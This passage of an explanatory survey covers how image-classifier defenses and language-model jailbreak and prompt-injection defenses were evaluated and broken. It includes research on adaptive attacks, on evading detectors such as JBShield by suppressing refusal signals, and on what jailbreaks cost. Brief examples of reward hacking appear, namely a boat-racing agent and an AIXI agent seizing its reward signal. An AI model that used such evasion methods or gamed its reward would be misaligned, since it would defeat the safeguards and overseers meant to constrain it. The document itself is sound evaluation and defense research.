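| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 40.22% | 18.50% |
| Originally reported | 47.04% | 43.17% | 52.4% |

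Two of the four attacks each fail badly on one of these networks. PGD with the training loss barely lowers the accuracy of the network by Atzmon and co-authors, because the network's scores are so large that nearly all the gradients round to zero. FAB finds no adversarial examples for the network by Xiao and co-authors. Square Attack is the strongest of the four on that network, although it is the weakest on Mądry and colleagues' network.

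Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random parts, most of them from papers at leading conferences. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one network, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. The original paper on the remaining network had used PGD from 180 starting points, and its figure differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 points. Croce and Hein also tested nine networks with random parts, averaging the gradient over 20 runs as in EOT, and for seven of these the accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure.

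The networks fall into two fairly different groups. For the 36 whose accuracy changed by 10 points or less, the loss was usually a few points, so the claims were slightly optimistic. The claims for the other 13 were mostly false. A package that takes no skill to run could separate the groups, although the original authors, who knew their own defenses far better, had not done so.

### RobustBench

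Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this test into a public leaderboard. An earlier site relied on volunteers to check the claims it collected, but they did not check often enough. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on every submitted network itself, with the same limits on how much the attack may change the input. On CIFAR-10 these are 8/255 per input value, or an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 in a separate ranking. The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The team invites outsiders to lower the second figure with adaptive attacks.

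The leaderboard also excludes some defenses. A network must have gradients that are not generally zero, always give the same answer for the same input, and not run an optimization of its own before answering. These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, and they would have excluded at least six of the seven ICLR defenses that failed in 2018. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard test works reliably on such defenses, and that they prefer trustworthy figures to a ranking open to everyone. They concede that this may bias the leaderboard, since a defense that makes random choices could be excellent and still not appear on it.

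Mądry and colleagues' network, among the best in 2018, has 44.04% accuracy under attack on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10. The top entry had 66.56% in 2021 and 73.71% in April 2026. The 2026 leader is a very large network from a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained with 300 million synthetic images. This is steady progress on a problem with a long record of false announcements, and most of it seems to have come from refining adversarial training and giving it more data.

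Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 networks on this leaderboard, with an average accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack. The newest dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or fewer people are submitting. Bunzel's main complaint is that authors report accuracy on unaltered images, as the 2019 guide recommends, but seldom compare it with what an ordinary network achieves. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. Bunzel matched 96 of the robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a related design, and the robust ones were on average 7.59 points less accurate. Anyone who uses one of these networks accepts more mistakes on ordinary images in return for protection against attacks that may never happen.

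### Passing the checks with masked gradients

After the five warning signs were published, researchers began to conclude that a defense showing none of them did not get its robustness from masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers as examples of this reasoning and gives a counterexample.

The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had checked for the five signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues tested the defense on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, with changes of up to 4/255 per input value, but did not repeat those checks. They compared it with the same network, also adversarially trained, but without the noise.

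| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.12% | 82.02% |
| One-step attack | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| PGD, 10 steps, gradient averaged over 25 runs | | 44.50% |

The noise seems to add almost ten points of robustness, but once the attacker averages the gradient, the network does worse than it would without the noise. Judging by the table, the checks missed this because the noise blurs the gradient without destroying it, so PGD still beats the one-step attack by more than ten points, as it should. The five signs detect an attack that has stopped working but are much less likely to detect one that is only weakened.

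Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, and warn that the longer list may still miss some cases. It would certainly miss an attack with the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues later broke the detector by Roth and co-authors completely, but at first they saw no clear warning sign in the paper, partly because it reported little besides detection rates.

The 2019 guide has the same limit and acknowledges it. It calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and says that some useless defenses would probably pass every item, while some of the strongest, including Mądry and colleagues', do not. The first item warns readers not to follow the list mindlessly. Some papers have still treated the list as a form to fill in. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on training one network to attack another,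 goes through the checklist in an appendix. Its entry under "State a precise threat model" lists things the defense does not contain, such as a detector and a denoiser, but does not mention what the attacker knows or may change. The defense may still be good, and the paper reports several different attacks, but an entry like this doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the claim is true.

### When the standard test becomes the old attack

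AutoAttack has not changed much since 2020, so it is a static evaluation for any later defense. It is much better than the attacks of 2016, but designers can still tune a defense, deliberately or not, until its score goes up. Croce and colleagues foresaw this and invited adaptive attacks from others for that reason.

For example, the second entry on the leaderboard uses MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a network someone else has already trained, in this case the network at the top of the list. The figures below are from RobustBench. The CIFAR-100 row is from its ranking for that dataset, which is similar but has 100 labels.

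| | Original network, lowest known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add about two points. The last column uses the same self-adjusting PGD combined with BPDA. With BPDA, the gain disappears on both datasets, and the network is slightly less robust than it was without MeanSparse. The differences are small, but the mistake and the remedy are the same as in 2018. The correction has not reached everyone. Bunzel names the MeanSparse network as the most robust of the 98 and gives its accuracy as 75.28%.

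AutoAttack can also overestimate how robust a defense is. It reduced the accuracy of the network by Xiao and co-authors to 18.50%, not the claimed 52.4%, but a reader might still conclude that the defense does some good. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense reduced accuracy to 0.16%. They may have used a different copy of the network, since they give the originally claimed accuracy as 50.0%, but that is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

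On a plain classifier with adversarial training, however, AutoAttack seems to leave very little for other attacks to find. A further attack lowered measured robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56% for the top network of 2021, and from 42.67% to 42.66% for the top CIFAR-100 network. AutoAttack is most reliable on the kind of network its designers developed it for and least reliable on networks with unusual components, which new defenses usually have. Croce and Hein claimed only that it should be the minimal test for a new defense.

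### What a proof covers

A certified defense avoids these difficulties with attacks, but its proof covers nothing beyond the stated limit. The linear classifier from the first section gives its image a score of 2, and the label stays the same while the score is above zero. A change of ε in every input can move the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × ε, or 30.72ε, so the proof holds up to ε = 0.065. An attacker who may change each value by 0.07 can lower the score by as much as 2.15, which is enough to change the label. The proof also doesn't cover rotation, because even a slight turn can change many pixels by much more than 0.065.

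People choose these limits for convenience as well as realism. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited but still think it worth studying, because a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a real attacker with more freedom.

A proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, so together they bound the true value. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network whose designers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images keep their correct label when each pixel value may change by up to 0.3. The designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under their own attack, and AutoAttack lowered that figure to 93.96%. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points, and no future attack can push it below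 93.32%. Results this tight are unusual because proven lower limits often fall far below the true value, particularly for networks not trained with a proof in mind.

### An upper estimate

Most defenses have no proof, so their designers have only the attacks. For the network at the top of the leaderboard, the evidence supports this statement:

An attacker who knows everything about the network and may change each input value by up to 8/255 can reduce its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images to 73.71% or lower.

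Designers would like to make claims like the one in the first section, that a network classifies *at least* 47% of images correctly under attack, but no number of failed attacks can prove such a claim. They can, however, give reasons to think the true accuracy is not much lower than their estimate. Those reasons are stronger if the attacks were varied, if people who wanted to break the defense designed some of them specifically for it, and if the estimate has stopped falling. Mądry and colleagues' network has such a history. Its reported accuracy was 47.04%, and two years of new attacks by many people who wanted to break it lowered that figure by three points. A defense that has only just passed its first evaluation has almost no such history, even though its results table reports the same kind of number.

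## The same failures in defenses for language models

Around 2023, researchers turned from image classifiers to language models, which faced two new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for building explosives. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page, and these divert the model from the user's task. If the model can send messages or delete files, it may do so for the attacker. Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. A lower rate means a better defense, whereas robust image classifiers have high accuracy under attack.

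Papers proposing new defenses often reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Their team included Tramèr and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The twelve defenses fall into four families:

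- *Prompting* adds text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned against known attacks.
- *Training* uses examples of attacks to teach the model to resist them. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections.
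- *Filtering* puts a separate detector before or after the model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor work this way.
- *Secret knowledge* relies on a hidden check. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and rejects the input if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway.

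Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with the methods they thought most likely to work. Every method repeats a cycle of generating inputs, scoring how close each comes to success, and building the next round from the best ones. The four kinds of attacker differ in who or what generates the inputs.

The gradient attacker is a program that uses the model's gradients to choose which words to swap. Nasr and colleagues consider such programs unreliable on text and used one only against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes an input, receives the defended system's response and a score, and revises the input, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts its weights toward whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the methods section of each defense's paper. The search attacker uses language models without further training. One rewrites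 promising earlier inputs, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the search ends after at most 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch an agent's reasoning and actions in response to each input they wrote.

The MetaSecAlign paper reported that prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work with tools such as email and calendars. The search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting cut the success rate of AgentDojo's own fixed attack to 1%, but the search attacker still succeeded 99% of the time.

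The table gives more of their AgentDojo results, with the defenses protecting two models. The second column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed with the defense in place.

| Defense | Tasks completed (Gemini) | Fixed attack (Gemini) | Search attacker (Gemini) | Fixed attack (GPT-5 Mini) | Search attacker (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
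| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense in place, so a defense that does nothing would have gotten a perfect score on that test.

Some of the defenses gave partial protection. PIGuard cut the search attacker's success rate against Gemini from 100% to 71%, though the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting cut the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini figures. This is plausible, since they ran the search only once per scenario, but they did not show it.

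Defenses that depend on a secret did worse once the attacker knew how they worked. With MELON protecting Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of it. Data Sentinel's designers had tested it against some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues gave the protected model one task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and had the reinforcement-learning attacker make it do another, such as spotting spam. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and the detector missed the attack every time.

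StruQ, a defense trained on examples of prompt injections, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. They compare such defenses to image networks trained on weak or precomputed attacks, which resisted those attacks but few others. Adversarial training worked for images because Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks against the network throughout training.

### People against programs

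Programs find adversarial examples for images far better than people do. For language models, Nasr and colleagues compared the human contestants with the automated search attacker on 29 scenarios that both had tried. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favors the contestants, because hundreds of people made separate attempts and the search attacker had one run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of them, and the search attacker beat the other two. So a skilled person did about as well as the search attacker, and the contestants together did much better than either.

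The contest also shows how much a defense can slow an attacker, which a final success rate hides. In one scenario, contestants attacked a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it acts. Their submissions succeeded 11.1% of the time without MELON and 0.4% with it. If every try were independent, an attacker would need about 6 tries for an even chance of success without the defense and about 170 with it. MELON is therefore useful against someone who gets only a few tries, or whom the operator can catch after a few dozen failures, but of little use against someone who can keep trying.

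These rates per submission are only rough guides because they depend on who was attacking. For example, PromptGuard appeared to make it easier to attack five of the six models in its scenario, and there is no obvious reason why a filter would do that.

### What the study left out

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left one kind of defense out of the twelve they tested. Some systems plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an instruction planted in an email cannot add an action to the plan. One example is CaMeL, whose designers include several members of the same team. The attacks would have been guaranteed to fail against such systems in most of the chosen scenarios. An agent built this way is less useful, however, because it cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. Certified defenses for images involve a similar trade-off. The twelve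 failures are evidence about defenses that need a model or a detector to resist malicious text after reading it.

### Worse than a decade earlier

Nasr and colleagues call the adaptive testing of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. They found that researchers proposing a defense usually either reused a fixed list of jailbreaks or injections that had worked on earlier models, or ran a published attack program without adapting it to the defense, often with little computing power.

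This criticism is a little harsh on the newer researchers, since few of the teams behind the ten image detectors of 2017 had run an adaptive attack either. Unlike the newer researchers, those teams had programs that reliably broke undefended networks with little compute, so they could tell a working attack from a broken one. But the newer researchers could have read ten years of papers about the mistake.

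### Circuit Breakers and JBShield

Two defenses that work on a model's internal signals failed even though their designers tested them more carefully than with a list of old jailbreaks. One of them, Circuit Breakers, trains a model so that a harmful request pushes its internal signals in an unrelated direction, which is meant to stop the model from continuing with a harmful answer. Its designers tested it with an attack that changes the numbers representing the input inside the model instead of the words, which gives the attacker more freedom than any user has. In 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded 100% of the time on both models the designers had released, according to Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

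Ordinary users, who can only type text, cannot run such an attack, but Circuit Breakers also failed against a text-only one. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

JBShield is a detector that computes two scores from a model's internal signals. One measures how strongly a prompt resembles harmful requests, and the other how strongly it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. Its designers adapted an attack to the defense by making it lower the harmfulness score and raise the jailbreak score, and they reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. But an attacker has no reason to raise either score. Getting one score below its threshold is enough to avoid detection, so raising the jailbreak score worked against the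 attack.

Derya and Sunar instead tried to lower only the harmfulness score while suppressing the signals that lead the model to refuse. Their first, simpler versions did not work consistently, and each failure guided the next version. The final attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five settings and 53.4% in the best one. JBShield also has a second part that tries to correct the model's behavior after a detection, and with this part switched on, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. The detector is calibrated on example prompts, and the attack kept working when Derya and Sunar varied the number of examples from 10 to 50.

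They tested one small model, and about half of their attacks failed, so JBShield does make attacks harder, but the claimed success rate for attacks was 0%. Roth and co-authors had made the same mistake with their image detector when they designed an attack on their own defense and aimed it at the wrong thing.

### Nobody can say exactly what counts as success

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a jailbreak test depends on deciding whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers at first searched the answers for set phrases, and now usually ask another language model to judge them.

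Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. An input that fools the model may also fool the judge. The measurement can even be circular. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defense blocks every answer that a certain judge calls harmful, and researchers then score the defense with the same judge, so it gets a perfect score by definition.

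Judges also disagree with each other. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had two common judges grade more than five million answers and found that success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. They also cite evidence that judges wrongly call answers from Circuit Breakers models harmful more often than answers from other models. A 100% success rate against that defense would therefore be weak evidence if nobody had read the answers, but Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

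Judging errors add up when an attack makes many tries and counts as successful if the judge labels any of the answers harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers harmful. An attack that never works but tries 100 times on each request will appear to succeed on 63% of requests. Beyer and colleagues recommend separating such attacks from those that submit a single finished prompt, and accounting for the judge's error rate.

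This is less of a problem for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear, since, for example, an agent has either sent an email or not. It is harder to build a realistic set of tasks for the agent.

### An attacker without limits

The perturbation budget for images comes from the task. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has not fooled a classifier that answers "dog", so the attacker has to stay close to the original. A language model's harmful answer is harmful whatever the user typed, so there is no natural limit on the input, which can be any text of any length in any language. If the weights are public, an attacker can also retrain the model.

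Without a limit on the attacker's inputs, researchers can't make the kind of claim that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018, which specified a dataset, an ε and a percentage. They can't prove such a claim either, because a proof has to cover a defined set of inputs. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers trying to understand the problem work on narrow, well-defined versions of it, as the field did with small changes to images. They acknowledge that even this narrow image problem is still unsolved after ten years.

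They also consider the view that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones. This seems right when the knowledge can be divided into separate pieces and less convincing when only the complete answer is dangerous, but nobody has a good way of measuring which case is more common.

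Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the user supplies a hidden phrase, and attackers would try to extract the key. Researchers would not need a judge, and everyone would know that a successful input exists. Schwinn and colleagues concede that such exercises could give researchers false confidence, because real attackers have to get past a whole system of filters and monitors and may find weaknesses that no exercise includes.

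### Weak automatic search

The usual automatic attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of text that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. With its standard settings, it tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, so it runs the model 256,000 times to find a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

This is so slow because text can't be changed in small steps. PGD works on images because a slightly brighter pixel changes the loss slightly, so the gradient predicts what a small step will do. Swapping one word for another can change the model's answer in ways the gradient doesn't predict. The number of possible strings doesn't explain the slowness. If a model has 100,000 different tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, but a small image has far more allowed versions than that, and PGD can find an adversarial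 one in a few dozen steps.

This weakness makes it harder to tell whether an attack is working. For images, one of the five warning signs was that an attack failed on some inputs even when it could change them without limit. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this test does not work for language models, because attacks with no limit often fail even on undefended models unless people put a lot of work into them. A success rate of zero may mean that the defense is strong, that the attack is weak, or that the model would have refused anyway.

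Small technical choices also change the results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one model with several reasonable settings, varying details such as conversation formatting and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Test sets are also small, usually 100 to 500 harmful requests and in some papers as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

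These sources of error could easily reverse the order of two defenses whose scores differ by ten points, but they cannot explain a rise from 2% to 96%. Beyer and colleagues similarly concede that small test sets are good enough for large effects, so the main finding of the 2025 study does not depend on settling these questions.

Schwinn and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that outsiders would re-test language-model defenses less often than image defenses, because the attacks cost much more and many researchers lack the resources. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defenses within the year, but much of their team worked at three of the richest AI companies. The cost may also be falling, since AI agents have begun to write better attack programs, as in *Claudini*.

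Defenders of language models have one advantage over defenders of image classifiers. A language model's answer is text, so a second model can read it and block it if it contains something dangerous, whatever input produced it. An image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a filter nothing to examine. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for filters on language model output, but argue that the problem as a whole has become harder.

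### Defenses that survived their authors' attacks

Some defenses published in 2026 have done much better against adaptive attacks. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement detector called Representation Trajectory Verification. It uses the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal signals that goes with refusing a request. The detector measures how closely the signals match this pattern at several layers and positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt whose numbers look unlike those of ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful.

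The new detector scored 0.99 at separating the attack that had beaten JBShield from ordinary prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That attack was an old one, so Derya and Sunar then designed another with full knowledge of the new defense. Its best version succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They attribute this to a conflict for the attacker, who has to suppress the refusal pattern to get an answer but preserve it to avoid detection. The explanation makes sense, but so did the explanations for image defenses that were later broken.

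In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested two training methods on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both methods pair a plain prompt with a version that disguises the request or adds an injection. Activation consistency training teaches the model to have the same internal activations just before it answers either prompt, while bias-augmented consistency training teaches it to write the same output. A disguised harmful request should then get the same refusal as the plain one.

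Shah and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement-learning attacker against each defended model, citing the 2025 study as their reason. They also trained attackers against the undefended models, which is one of the most useful checks in the 2019 guide, and these attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With activation consistency training, the jailbreak success rate fell to near zero on three of the five models.

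The results for prompt injection were weaker and again show how misleading fixed attacks can be. These are the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Training method | Fixed attacks (one benchmark) | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Matching internal signals | 29.6% | 37.0% |

A developer who compared the two methods using only the fixed attacks would have picked the one that did worse against adaptive attacks. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model from Google, neither method held up against adaptive injections.

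Both teams did what the guidelines ask, which few language-model papers did before 2025. They also had the usual reasons to stop attacking once their attacks failed. Shah and colleagues used one kind of attacker and no human contestants, although humans had been the most successful attackers in the 2025 study. Until outsiders have spent some time trying to break these defenses, the figures of 7% and near zero are upper estimates of how robust they are. Those figures have been open to challenge for much less time than the one for Mądry and colleagues' network.

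### The price of a jailbreak

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026), the AI safety research organization FAR.AI tested four leading commercial models from the outside. It measured, under the same conditions for each model, how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak it into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000 |
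| GPT-5.6 Sol | no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | broken for under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | broken for under $300, and for $24 in its weakest area |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests. FAR.AI reports that two of the four systems, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted every attack it ran. This was a serious attempt by people who had not built the safeguards, so it is better evidence than a developer's own test. The outcome is also better than the 2025 results suggested, although those concerned separate defenses and not complete commercial systems.

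A price is a different kind of result from those in the image papers. Athalye and colleagues held that making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defense more robust, and Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that a defense isn't truly secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware. By that standard, $14,000 is very little. But attackers can't probe a commercial model in private, as they could a fixed file. Its developer can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and repair a weakness once someone uses it, so a higher price gives the developer more time and probably deters many attackers who have little money or patience.

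The $14,000 figure also depends on how FAR.AI searched. Its attacks did not find a universal jailbreak for less, but a better attack might. The results describe the systems as they were in July. Rando and colleagues warn that companies change their models and filters without announcing it, so such tests are hard to repeat, and it is hard to know whether a model has become more robust or its developer has only blocked the reported attacks.

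The cheap jailbreaks matter even for companies whose models held up, because someone who can't afford to break one model can turn to another. Breaking Grok 4.5 costs only $24, if that model is capable enough for his purpose. FAR.AI therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. It sets a common minimum made up entirely of defenses that AI developers already use in their products, so the requirements are practical.

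Outsiders have had few other ways to compare companies. Twelve companies published safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but the commitments in them are difficult to verify from outside, according to *Second key update*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report. There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI.

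A minimum standard drawn from current practice can bring the weakest companies closer to the strongest, but it cannot require more than some company already does. A developer who adopts every defense on the list may also combine them badly. To find out, the developer would need to run the kind of test that FAR.AI ran for the leaderboard, and repeat it whenever the model or its filters changed.

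## The argument alignment writers drew from the broken defenses

Besides worrying about jailbreaks, alignment researchers propose safety measures, such as training methods, monitors and tests for hidden aims, for AI systems that may one day be more capable than the people checking them. They have cited the research on adversarial examples in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some point out that adversarial examples exist, which shows that a model can agree with people about nearly every ordinary input and still have learned something other than what they meant to teach it. Others point out that defenses kept failing after the researchers who proposed them had tested them, which shows that researchers often could not tell whether they had fixed the problem.

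Someone who accepts only the first fact can still be optimistic, because people may learn to remove a weakness that everyone can see. The second fact is a reason to doubt that they will know when they have removed it.

### Citing only the examples

Zack Davis makes only the first point in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), a widely linked essay on the forum LessWrong. He explains that a program trained to recognize birds may have learned a "squiggly" set of pictures that excludes some obvious birds and includes some obvious non-birds. For alignment, he worries that a function that judges whether an action looks good could be right on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe for steering an enormous search, because the search will turn up highly unnatural inputs.

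Davis doesn't mention the many broken defenses. The only defense he discusses is adversarial training, which held up, and he ends mildly hopeful. His main reason is an experiment by Guy Gaziv and two colleagues, who altered pictures until adversarially trained classifiers changed their answers. The changes measured up to 30 in ℓ2 distance, while two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for less than a second also changed their answers, but random changes of the same size had no such effect. Davis takes this as a sign that the networks had learned to classify animals much as people do.

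He also quotes a 2018 exchange between two alignment theorists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to go on producing "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power people used. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. The network that now leads the CIFAR-10 ranking is very large and was trained on a great deal of extra data, which gives Christiano's guess some support, but it still gets about a quarter of the attacked images wrong. The two disagreed about whether robustness is achievable. The broken defenses have little bearing on that, because they are evidence about whether people can recognize robustness.

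The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) mentions the failures once, saying that defenses "are currently struggling to keep pace with attacks" and citing the 2018 study of the ICLR defenses.

They do warn elsewhere that expert testing isn't enough and that safety solutions must also stand the test of time. Their example is Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map, which passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before somebody found the flaw. It is a little surprising that they chose a 19th-century proof, since Carlini was one of the agenda's authors and by 2021 his own work offered many such cases from machine learning.

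Their main link between adversarial examples and alignment is of the first kind. Suppose a developer trains a network to score how well an outcome matches what people want, then trains a second system to get high scores. Training rewards the second system for finding the first one's errors, much as an attacker looks for a classifier's. In one boat-racing game, a learning agent got a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that scoring networks have to be adversarially robust, and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

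### The older claim from cryptography

The idea that a designer's own tests prove little is older than any of these texts, and alignment writers first took it from cryptography. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AI safety mindset*, quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's observation that anyone can invent a cipher that he himself cannot break. Only years of analysis by the best cryptographers can show that others can't break it either. For example, Philip Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme in college that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

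Yudkowsky gives a logical reason for the difference between ciphers and bridges. An engineer has to find one design d that stands up. A cryptographer has to find one design d such that every attack a fails against it:

there is a d such that, for all a, a does not break d.

Many failed attacks make it more likely that a defense resists every attack, but they don't prove it. Security engineers therefore presume that a new scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. The article on Arbital, a former online encyclopedia, adds that this presumption is also needed because people are reluctant to search hard for faults in their own designs.

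The article does not discuss image classifiers, and none of this depends on them. It does argue from alignment's own track record. Most earlier proposals for making AI safe turned out to be incomplete, so the next one probably will too. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that the agent could collect more reward by seizing the signal for itself.

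Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (late 2019) argues from the strength of future optimizers and does not cite the broken defenses. Pace imagines prison staff who watch inmates in one office and reward good work there. The inmates will work well in that office and dig an escape tunnel from the next one. Similarly, he thinks, researchers who understand part of an AI system can get more useful work out of it without making it any safer. He also argues that anyone who patches each flaw as it appears, then relaxes, is assuming that nothing more capable than people will look for similar flaws.

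Schneier's remark is a rule of thumb from another field. The studies of broken defenses from 2017 to 2020 can add to this older reasoning by showing how often competent machine-learning researchers misjudged their own work and by how much, and anyone can rerun the code.

### Citing the failures

FAR.AI, which later published the jailbreak leaderboard, based an argument about alignment on these failures in its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023). The essay divides adversarial defenses into those that somebody has broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break. It grants that much the same could be said of ordinary software. But software security has improved, and most attackers can no longer break into a major operating system, whereas exploiting a machine-learning system is often alarmingly easy.

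The division is too simple for adversarial training. Many people have tried hard to break Mądry and colleagues' network and have lowered its accuracy only slightly. But FAR.AI asked whether an attacker can exploit a system at all, and a network that misclassifies more than half of the attacked images is exploitable. Its designers had not claimed otherwise, so a defense can work as well as claimed and still be too weak for a safety measure to depend on.

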